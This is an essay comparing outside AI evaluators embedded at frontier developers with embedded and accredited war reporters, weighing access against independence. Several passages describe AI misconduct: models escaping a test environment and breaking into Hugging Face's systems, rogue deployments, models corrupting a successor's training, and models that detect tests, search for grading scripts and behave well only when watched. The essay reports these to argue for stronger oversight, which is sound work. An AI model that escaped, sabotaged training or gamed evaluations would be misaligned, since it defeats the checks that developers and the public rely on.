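# Access and independence for evaluators working inside AI companies, compared with embedded and accredited journalists

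## What embedded evaluators and embedded reporters do

A frontier AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the most capable AI models, or the safety practices of the companies that train them, and reports what it finds. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also test their own models, and they know far more about them than outsiders do. But a developer that has spent heavily on a model has reasons to judge it favourably, and without evaluators the public would have to rely mostly on the developer's own account. Several of the best-known evaluators, including METR and Transluce, are nonprofits. Some governments also run testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

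Until 2026, evaluators did nearly all of this work from outside. Developers have since begun to give a few of them desks in company offices and access to internal systems, staff and documents that is closer to an employee's. Embedding in war reporting is similar. In 2003, the US military took hundreds of journalists into Iraq with its units under agreed rules. Embedded evaluators and embedded reporters both see what outsiders cannot, on terms that the host has largely written. Both arrangements raise the question of whether observers can keep their judgment independent.

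### The work, and three degrees of access

An evaluator usually starts with a testable concern, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or might secretly work against its instructions. The evaluator builds tasks to draw out the ability or behaviour, runs the model on them many times, and reads the transcripts to see whether a failure came from inability, refusal or a fault in the test. Finally, the evaluator decides what the results mean for the risk, which takes judgment because the same score can be reassuring or alarming depending on whether the model recognised that it was being tested and what safeguards surround it in use.

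How much of this an evaluator can do depends on the access the developer gives it. With a public model, the evaluator has roughly the same access as any customer. It needs no special permission, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. But by then people are already using the model, and the developer's filters keep the evaluator from seeing what the model could do without them.

In pre-deployment evaluation, the developer gives the evaluator access to a model before its release, normally through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in 2026. Sometimes the developer also supplies a variant trained without the usual refusals, or a model that it keeps for internal use. Most outside evaluation so far has been remote like this, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues,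 2026), a paper led by researchers at the governance institute GovAI.

An evaluator with a remote connection can see how a model responds but learns little about what the developer allows it to do inside the company, where models now write code, run experiments and monitor other models. The danger from this internal use depends on the model's permissions, how well the monitoring works and whether anybody reads the alerts. A developer could build a replica of these systems for outsiders to test, but Charnock and colleagues point out that an outsider would struggle to verify the replica, and that the original systems change all the time.

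An embedded assessment is meant to close that gap. Charnock and colleagues define it as one in which the evaluator has access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior researchers in alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend. In practice, the evaluator gets access to infrastructure such as monitoring systems and unreleased models, people to interview, and documents such as incident reports. The evaluator normally works on site, partly because a developer can protect its secrets better on its own laptops and premises than over the internet.

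The best evidence that the extra access matters comes from METR's first pilot at Anthropic. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The pilot was a single short exercise, and Charnock and colleagues, who recount it, argue for more embedding. Still, a tester with only a remote connection to a model seems unlikely to have found that flaw.

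Some outside reviews involve no testing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) solely on the company's internal version of that report, and called the review relatively lightweight. A reviewer working this way can find flaws in an argument but has to trust the facts it relies on.

### How embedding reached AI companies

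Anthropic and OpenAI both began embedding outside evaluators between March and November 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks probing part of Anthropic's agent monitoring, which Charnock and colleagues count as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. In July, OpenAI models escaped their environment during internal tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating, but they could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let evaluators in permanently, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. He made the pledge in *We Must Pace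 the Frontier* (2026), an essay that mainly argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates a matching promise by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, to the same day. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

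The phrase "employee-like" covers very different arrangements. Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that its own risk assessors use, and encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Сизов (2026) gives these details in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article for a Ukrainian technology site. The OpenAI pilots offer narrower access. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months under what its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), calls "scoped rules of access". Transluce will have access to a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including the raw text in which they reason before answering. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this is not comparable to employee-level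 access.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Both points are fair, but readers can't infer much about what an evaluator could see from the word "embedded" alone.

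### Embedded reporters and accredited correspondents

The US Department of Defense created its 2003 embedding programme partly in response to a dispute with news organisations over the 1991 Gulf War. The military had confined much of the press to small escorted pools during that war and reviewed their copy before release, which news organisations resented for years. For the invasion of Iraq, officials let reporters live, eat and travel with a single unit and file from the field. They expected the Iraqi government to spread false stories and wanted witnesses on the spot whom the public would believe. They also expected journalists living among the troops to give audiences at home a view of them that briefings could not.

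Roughly 600 to 800 journalists held places around the start of the war. The Pentagon gave most places to news organisations, which decided whom to send. Each reporter agreed to ground rules, most of which covered information that could endanger an operation.

Besides embedding reporters, news organisations could cover the war by sending unilateral reporters or attending official briefings. Unilateral reporters, who were not attached to a military unit, could talk to Iraqi civilians and choose where to go, but they had to find their own transport and had no troops to protect them. Terry Lloyd, a unilateral reporter for the British broadcaster ITN, died near Basra in the first days of the war, and a British inquest later found that American forces had unlawfully killed him. Official briefings took place chiefly at the US command's media centre in Qatar, where officers presented the campaign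 as a whole and reporters could do little to check what they heard. Large organisations used all three methods at once, and their editors combined the reports.

Accreditation is looser and more ordinary than embedding. An accredited correspondent holds a credential, such as a White House or Pentagon press pass, that gives access to a building or briefing and that the institution can withdraw. The correspondent goes home at night and may cover the same institution for decades. Accredited correspondents depend on the institution less than the embedded reporters of 2003, who relied heavily on their hosts for some weeks, but they have to consider whether they will still have access next year. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has the same concern.

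### Four parts of independence

Independence has at least four parts, and an evaluator or reporter can have some of them without the others.

**Who chooses the evaluators and reporters.** Anthropic and OpenAI each chose which organisations to admit. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff who come in, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Even strict inspection systems can give the host a say over individuals. Charnock and colleagues note that states must consent to the particular nuclear inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends them. The important question is whether the host can use this power to reject someone for being difficult. In 2003 the Pentagon allotted places to newspapers and broadcasters, which mostly decided for themselves whom to send.

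**Who pays.** METR is funded by donations, though developers have given it access to models and free tokens, the units they use to measure model use. Transluce takes no fee for its pilot, and OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and workspace. The military likewise fed and transported embedded reporters but did not pay their salaries. Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to developers. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The paper also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

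The prospect of money can also affect an evaluator's independence. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The prospect of a job can similarly tempt an individual evaluator. A cooling-off period addresses this by temporarily barring evaluators from working for organisations they have assessed. Some senior bank examiners in the United States face a one-year bar of this kind.

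Whoever controls access can admit an evaluator or reporter, widen or narrow what they see, and end the visit. An evaluator's access terms, the agreement that fixes what it may see, for how long, and what it may publish, settle part of this in advance but leave much open. Transluce can ask for more access as its pilot goes on, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what it got. Accredited correspondents are a useful comparison because the institution they cover has almost no power over them except through access. Their employers choose them, pay them and publish their work.

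In its October announcement, Anthropic says an evaluator needs independence, which it explains as holding no equity in the developer and not depending on it financially or operationally. On a strict reading, no embedded evaluator could be operationally independent, because it works on the developer's machines and in the developer's building for as long as the developer allows.

**Who controls publication.** Editorial control is the power to decide what a report concludes and how it words those conclusions. A redaction right is narrower, letting the developer remove information before publication but not rewrite the rest. A redaction is material if it affects the conclusions or the reader's ability to check them. Under the older terms that governed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole document. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after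 the company's comments. For the METR team now inside the company, Anthropic has given up the veto but kept a right to redact.

A developer can therefore influence a report much more or much less than its formal powers suggest. Anthropic did not need a veto to heavily affect METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and tell readers that redactions had occurred. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers move faster. One likely reason for the contrast with the earlier review is the depth of access, since an evaluator that has seen more secrets has more to leave out.

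### Capture, self-censorship and lost credibility

An embedded evaluator or reporter can fail to inform the public by misjudging what they see, by reporting it poorly, or because readers don't trust them. Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring system misses one in five harmful actions.

Capture occurs when a watcher's judgment drifts towards the interests or outlook of those it watches. After months among engineers who know how hard the problem is, a captured evaluator sincerely reports that a miss rate of one in five is quite respectable. The evaluator is not aware of holding anything back, so asking whether it feels independent will not reveal much.

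An evaluator that censors itself keeps its own judgment but softens what it writes. For example, it might find a result alarming, remember that its access agreement is up for renewal in the spring, and write that the system "has room for improvement", though nobody ordered the softer wording. Unlike a captured evaluator, it knows what it has done and might admit it in confidence. Redaction differs from self-censorship because the developer removes the material, and the evaluator may be able to tell readers about it.

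Readers may not believe an evaluator even when it has judged well and written candidly. If it has good reasons for calling the result tolerable, but readers dismiss the verdict because the developer picked the evaluator and withheld the evidence, the public is no better informed than if the work had never happened. Readers may also wrongly trust a captured evaluator because its reports are detailed and its staff are clearly expert.

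Distinguishing these problems matters in practice because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Rotating staff might slow capture, but it wouldn't make an evaluator less afraid of losing its access. Guaranteeing continued access would reduce that fear, but it wouldn't reduce capture and might even worsen it by lengthening the evaluator's stay. Publishing the access terms gives readers better grounds for believing or doubting the evaluator, but it doesn't change what the evaluator thinks.

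### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Embedded evaluators and embedded reporters are most alike in the bargain they make with their hosts. The host controls access and has its own reasons for granting it. The Pentagon wanted believable witnesses, and Anthropic writes that it wants to be publicly accountable for decisions whose basis it cannot fully publish. Some of the host's secrecy is justified, since revealing troop positions can get soldiers killed and revealing details of a model's training can help a competitor or a criminal. This makes it hard for an outsider to tell a necessary restriction from one that merely suits the host. Evaluators and reporters want access too, both for the public's sake and for their own standing.

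The two cases differ most in how easily others can check a report. A reporter's account of a battle could be compared with those of other embedded reporters, unilateral reporters and the people who lived in the town. Each saw a small part, but there were hundreds of them, so a false report ran some risk of exposure within days. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo will have six inside OpenAI. On many questions, such a team may be the only outsider that has seen the evidence, and readers of its report cannot send somebody else to look. The evidence may also stay secret for longer, since a training method can be sensitive for years, while an armoured column's position stops being secret once the column has moved on.

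Evaluators have to describe what they saw and also give a technical verdict, for instance on whether a monitoring system would catch a model that was working against its developer, whereas embedded reporters were not asked to certify that a military campaign was sound. The verdict depends on choices about tests and thresholds that few readers could assess even with all the evidence. An error of judgment therefore does more harm than it would in a war report, and is harder to spot. Evaluators can partly make up for this by repeating a test with one thing changed, which reporters could not do with the events they covered.

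Many evaluators help the company that hosts them as well as watch it. When METR finds a weakness, Anthropic can repair it. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are primarily for the company's own researchers, with publication as the work progresses. Mowshowitz likened this arrangement to contract work. Journalists generally regard advising the people they cover as a breach of their role, but for evaluators it is often a large part of their purpose. It gives them a shared project with the developer, which reporters embedded with a platoon did not have with the soldiers.

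In other ways, evaluators are better placed than embedded reporters to stay independent. Reporters in Iraq relied on the soldiers around them to stay alive, which probably affected their sympathies. An evaluator relies on the host company only for workspace and system access, so evidence of warmth between reporters and troops under fire can't be applied to evaluators without adjustment. Accredited correspondents, who are in no danger but want to keep their passes, may be a better guide to how evaluators feel.

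Сизов reports that Anthropic compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The examiners' daily work is closer to an evaluator's than any journalist's is, because they read internal records and deliver technical verdicts. But the law gives them access, and a bank that dislikes their conclusions cannot send them away. Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in by agreement, as the Pentagon did with reporters in 2003, and the press has worked on those terms for much longer.

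## The case for accepting access on the developer's terms

An evaluator who thinks a developer's terms are poor can still have good reason to accept them. The most worrying risks may be visible only from inside the company, and for now the developer decides who gets in. Many people in the field welcome embedding but want better terms. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after Amodei's pledge, more than 100 signatories said they were encouraged by the companies' offers and urged every frontier developer to embed evaluators. They also listed what such work needs to be credible, including full editorial control for the evaluator and no other significant business with the developer.

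### Testing the finished model comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is not enough. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. The paper's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it.

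The argument starts from internal use, which can begin long before any customer sees the model. Apollo warns that a misaligned model could use that time to start a rogue deployment or corrupt its successor's training. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines a rogue deployment as a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. An evaluation in the last week before release would come too late to prevent such harm.

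UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, has also proposed testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for instance when a model in training outperforms the best earlier ones or a released model gains a new tool such as web search. Developers could arrange much of this remotely by sending evaluators versions of the model sooner, so the point about timing supports earlier access more than it supports embedding.

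Apollo's next argument is a stronger reason to put evaluators inside companies. The danger from internal use depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model, so the same model could be much more dangerous at one company than at another. For its risk report, METR accordingly assessed companies instead of single models, on a schedule not tied to public releases. It asked whether the AI agents inside each company had the means to do harm, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed given the safeguards. Evaluators can learn a good deal about means and something about motive from remote tests, but opportunity depends largely on the company.

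The last step concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and to behave differently in each. Apollo Research (2026) pointed out in May that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless throughout an evaluation and behave harmfully afterwards. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive said that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, showed awareness of being tested 1–2% of the time, and that experimental models trained by reinforcement learning reached 20.6% (Hobbhahn, 2025). Some models searched for the script that would grade them. Covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers suppressed the awareness and fell when they increased it.

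Those figures are a year old and come from different kinds of model, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how fast it is growing. The experiment with suppressed awareness matters more here because it suggests that some good scores result from models detecting that they are being tested. Apollo concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. An evaluator inside the company might also read records of the model's ordinary work outside tests.

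### Checking what a company says about itself

Amodei argues for embedding on different grounds, starting from his call for developers to slow down. A company that slows down loses ground to any rival that only pretends to, so it needs a way to know whether the others have kept their word. Amodei therefore puts embedded evaluators first in his plan and calls them "the key step for *verifiability*" of any such promise. They would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they are trained. More ambitiously, he also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

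He also admits that a company's own reports cannot do this job. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he writes, in a line quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Even an entirely honest company can leave out something important because its staff never thought to look for it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) makes a similar case for outside assessors, as a protection against "self-confirmation".

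Anthropic says that publishing all the evidence about risks would help malicious actors and reveal commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing power and training. It proposes to show the sensitive material to evaluators, who would then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Suppose a developer says that nothing in its training rewards a model for hiding its reasoning. Publishing the whole training method would let anyone check this, but it would also give the method to competitors. An evaluator could instead read the method and report whether the statement is true. Apollo Research argues that a third party can make a developer's claim more credible in this way without disclosing anything sensitive.

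Accepting access on the developer's terms works best when the developer has made a definite claim and there is an accepted way to check it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports a role for outside evaluators but doubts that these conditions are met yet. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Evaluators therefore rely largely on judgment, which readers can't examine if the evidence stays secret. Cotra thinks safety standards cannot develop on that basis. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report the outcome publicly. That would address the claims' vagueness, but the methods for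 checking them would still have to improve.

### Five benefits, and who bears the costs

Charnock and colleagues list five benefits of embedding, two of which overlap with the arguments above. Embedded evaluators can better assess risks that depend on internal systems and practices. They can also investigate in more depth, because they understand the context and can follow up a surprising result soon after it appears.

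Another reason to accept the developer's terms is that its own premises are more secure. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that secrecy matters to evaluators too. An evaluator has to keep its test questions private, because a developer that saw them could train a model to answer them. Working on the developer's machines may make it harder to keep the questions private.

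Embedded evaluators can also help prevent accidents by finding weaknesses in time for the developer to fix them. When an accident happens anyway, investigators who already have access and know the systems can start sooner. With an arrangement made in advance, METR and Redwood Research could at least have argued about post-incident access before the Hugging Face break-in, though this would not have guaranteed them better access.

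Charnock and colleagues weigh these benefits against several drawbacks. Evaluators on site are likely to come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident. They may uncover something improper that damages the company's reputation or exposes it to legal action. The work also takes staff time on both sides. Charnock and colleagues think careful design can keep these problems manageable, and they recommend that developers begin now and treat the first arrangements as a starting point. Most of the burden falls on the developer, which helps explain why developers ask for so much control in return.

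### Why evaluators settle for less than they want

Developers have let embedded evaluators in voluntarily, which weakens an evaluator's bargaining position. If an evaluator insists on publishing without any redaction, the developer can decline and go on issuing its own reports, or invite a less demanding organisation. The evaluator's alternative is to go back to testing through a remote connection, if the developer still offers one. Since the developer loses less when talks fail, it can hold out for longer. Even well-designed terms produce no findings if the developer will not accept them.

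Mowshowitz, who is often critical of OpenAI, accepts part of this reasoning. He thinks people should be happy about OpenAI's pilots, which came "when no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". He also says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised, and hopes they will lead to it.

Accepting access on the developer's terms could lead to wider access by setting a precedent. Once a developer has let outsiders read its monitoring records without harm, it and its competitors will find it harder to tell the next evaluator that such access is impossible. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how this pressure can spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. He calls the general effect a "Race to the Top".

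Events since September partly fit this account. Altman matched Amodei's pledge, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support. Later that month, companies promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. By November, Amodei was proposing embedded evaluators as one of five elements of future legislation, and said Anthropic hoped to formalise its voluntary steps over time.

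Terms have loosened as well. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from contracts that required assessors to get its written approval before publishing and to keep the terms confidential. A year later, it agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work. But a precedent can also set a low standard, because if OpenAI's narrower pilots come to count as embedding, other developers can offer the same and say they have kept up.

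### The same bargain in war reporting

Supporters of embedding reporters also argued that it was better than the pool system used in the 1991 Gulf War. More than a thousand journalists gathered in Saudi Arabia for that war, but the pools that went out with ground units had room for fewer than 200. The military often controlled how pool reporters' copy got back from the field, and some reports arrived too late to be useful. This hurt the military too, because Army commanders who had kept reporters at a distance later found that few independent witnesses had seen some of their largest tank battles.

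Christopher Paul and James Kim assessed the 2003 programme in *Reporters on the Battlefield* (2004), a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military. They compared embedding with older ways of handling war reporters, such as pools, censorship and exclusion, and concluded that it balanced the interests of the military, the press and the public better than the earlier methods had.

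Embedding offered the military the believable witnesses it wanted, under ground rules that protected its plans. It offered news organisations far more places near the fighting, and it offered the public more first-hand reporting, soon enough to compare with officials' statements that day. Paul and Kim recognised that an embedded reporter might lose objectivity or mistake one unit's experience for the whole war, and they saw unilateral reporting as a necessary complement.

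Their verdict supports accepting a host's terms, since the restrictions of 2003 came with a large increase in what reporters could see. But it was published only a year after the invasion, and the pools of 1991 were an easy standard to beat. Remote testing is a similarly low standard for embedded assessment, and an arrangement can improve on it greatly and still give the public too little information.

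The years between the two wars also lend some support to the argument from precedent. In 1992 the Pentagon and major news organisations agreed on nine principles for covering combat, including one that pools should not be the standard method. They could not agree on a tenth, about military review of copy, but in 2003 most embedded reporters could file without routine review. The press had accepted what it could get and later gained most of the rest, but this took more than a decade. It also had leverage, because the Pentagon could hardly reach the American public without newspapers and television networks. A developer, by contrast, can publish its own safety report and needs an evaluator mainly so that people will believe it.

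### What has to be true for the bargain to pay

Accepting poor terms makes most sense if they are temporary. Mowshowitz treats them as a bridge, and Charnock and colleagues as a starting point. Both assume that access will widen and the developer's control over publication will shrink. Evaluators seem to expect this. Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked under a veto, wrote that they expected different terms to govern future work. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report. The first agreements may therefore make the eventual standards better or worse.

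Evaluators also need the freedom and the means to end the arrangement, and to say why, if a developer narrows their access or blocks an important finding. An organisation whose funding and reputation depend on having access may never use its right to leave. In 2003 a newspaper that withdrew its reporter from a platoon usually had other ways to cover the war, but an evaluator that leaves a developer may lose its only way to examine the systems it was there to assess.

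Finally, readers have to know the limits of what the evaluator saw and was allowed to publish. Otherwise they could mistake a narrow, heavily restricted assessment for a thorough one and be worse informed than if there had been no assessment. Besides disclosing that Anthropic had redacted its report, METR had the right to tell readers whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Apollo Research treats its right to describe the restrictions on its work as an essential part of the OpenAI pilot. Apollo warns that even with full disclosure, embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or developers give their findings little weight when deciding what to build.

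## The case for staying outside or refusing the terms

An evaluator can accept that the worst risks are visible only from inside a company and still think it should decline to work there, because a developer that chooses its assessors and limits what they see can gain a reputation for openness while facing little scrutiny. On this view, the public would be better off knowing that nobody independent had checked than relying on a restricted evaluation.

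### From selection to false reassurance

The argument is that the developer picks the evaluator, and the evaluator adjusts what it asks and says because it needs to be invited back. The public then learns that outsiders were inside the company and takes their presence as a sign that things are under control.

Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI risk group Torchbearer Community, argues that evaluators depend on AI companies for access, timing and the terms of non-disclosure agreements, and that evaluators and companies share people and a culture. Some people have worked on both sides. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before working at OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at UK AISI between two periods at OpenAI. But a shared background doesn't always produce deference. After OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Wang and their colleague Korbak in October, the three wrote *OpenAI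 cannot make AI safe on its own*, which defends close work with outside experts as a safety mechanism in itself.

Only the claim that evaluators adjust their work to get invited back depends on their motives. It fails for an evaluator who has other income and work, or who cares more about the truth than about being invited back. Selection and false reassurance can mislead the public even when the evaluator is honest.

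Ten evaluators might all find that a monitoring system misses one harmful action in five, but sincerely disagree about whether that is tolerable. If six think it is unacceptable and four think it is tolerable, a developer that invites three of the four will get three favourable verdicts, even though every evaluator has reported their honest view. The developer may not intend this, since it will tend to see people who share its outlook as reasonable.

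Letting the developer choose the questions has a similar effect. In September, OpenAI published four areas that it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). An honest evaluator who keeps to a developer's list may answer every question on it correctly and still miss a danger outside it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, see a wider tension because the companies that make and sell AI also help design and promote the evaluations, which double as marketing.

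A developer can gain only so much from choosing its own evaluators. It wants people to believe the results, so a lenient or obscure evaluator is of little use to it. Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI's terms but called its four assessors good picks. As a partial remedy, the AI Evaluator Forum letter proposes that each developer embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with company staff. At OpenAI, the scope of the work is a bigger worry than the choice of organisations.

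Readers are falsely reassured when they assume that an evaluator with access found out what they need to know. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to ensure that outsiders' access to company operations produces useful results. Access gives an evaluator only an opportunity to gather evidence. How much its report should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the evaluator was to find a problem if there was one.

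Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's monitoring has a serious flaw. An evaluator that may examine only a small part of the system, and so would have only a 10% chance of finding such a flaw, truthfully reports that it found none. The reader should now put the chance of a flaw at about 28%. But a reader who assumes that the evaluator had a 90% chance of finding one will put it at about 4%.

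Embedded work can also alarm people rather than reassure them. According to NPR, METR's November report on AI-accelerated research at Anthropic led to worry about AI systems building even more powerful ones, and to calls for new regulation. Still, Alfour objects that even a trustworthy warning matters only if somebody has to act on it. In his view, no meaningful regulation yet stops or constrains a model because of an evaluation result.

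### Objections to OpenAI's November terms

Much of the criticism of OpenAI's pilots is that their terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that embedded auditing can work only if auditors see what an employee sees, and that bringing them in for one defined task is not enough. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly retreating from.

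Freedom to look around a company's systems matters most for finding problems that nobody has thought of. An evaluator hired to check one training run will report on that run, but with wider access might also notice that a neighbouring team has switched off an alert.

Assessors can also find such problems by talking to staff, who "help you find your blind spots", as Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR. But if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. The rule makes it hard for a worried engineer to raise something quietly with an assessor, and employees with the most awkward things to say may be especially reluctant to talk once OpenAI knows.

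OpenAI gave several reasons for its approach besides the lack of any standard for embedded evaluation. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors are getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for testing key safety claims. The company told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. It also presents the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

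Some of this is reasonable, since a short pilot needs a focus and an engineer's passing remark can be wrong. The criticism also applies more to some of the four assessors than to others. METR's planned work covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and within that run METR is to set its own priorities and choose its experiments.

Apollo's experience is the best evidence for the critics so far. Apollo went ahead even though it had said beforehand that the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". The announced plan had included several models, their training records and the systems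 that monitor them.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the claims Apollo had been asked to examine.

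The talks continue, so Apollo may still get more access. The episode supports both sides of the argument over such deals. Apollo accepted less access than it thought necessary and, by its account, then got even less, as opponents of these deals predict. But it complained publicly while it still needed OpenAI's cooperation, which it would not have done if it had adjusted what it said to keep its access.

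### Testing without an invitation

People who refuse a developer's terms can still test its products. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues examined how third parties such as academics, journalists and civil society groups could hold the makers of algorithms to account. They compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health, and concluded that more audits alone were unlikely to bring accountability. Outsiders also need institutions that help them get access, protect them, and make sure that somebody acts on what they find.

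Facial analysis is one of the clearest successes of outside testing. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not tested, still misidentified the gender of 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

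The researchers did not need permission to publish, and anyone could repeat the test. But the systems were already on sale, and each answer was clearly right or wrong. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a model is hiding its intentions.

Outsiders who test today's models also face legal and practical obstacles. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that none of the seven major developers reviewed offered comprehensive protection for third-party research. Their terms of service often forbade the tests that safety researchers most need to run, such as trying to bypass a model's safeguards to study threats to national security. Researchers who broke the terms risked a ban or legal action. For example, the image-generation company Midjourney suspended the film artist Reid Southen, who had been publishing evidence that its system could closely reproduce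 scenes from films.

It is hard to say how much research these rules have prevented, because studies that researchers were afraid to start leave few traces. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Raji listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, a group that promotes legal protection for security research, said that real examples of deterred research would greatly help the case for reform.

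In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical one). A university or another trusted body could vet applicants in advance to stop criminals from posing as researchers, and suspended researchers could appeal. The proposal also covers companies' existing research programmes, which Longpre and colleagues considered a poor substitute because the company chooses who takes part. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

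Software companies had long offered such protection to people who look for security flaws. Some AI developers did the same, but their protection often didn't cover research on bias or harmful advice. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the law against breaking digital locks, largely because it attributed the researchers' difficulties to the companies' control of their own platforms.

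The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI went further. Developers that sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done, promise not to retaliate legally or technically against the independent evaluators they give access to, as long as those evaluators follow certain rules. This protects an evaluator's right to publish, but the developer still has a large say in who counts as an evaluator.

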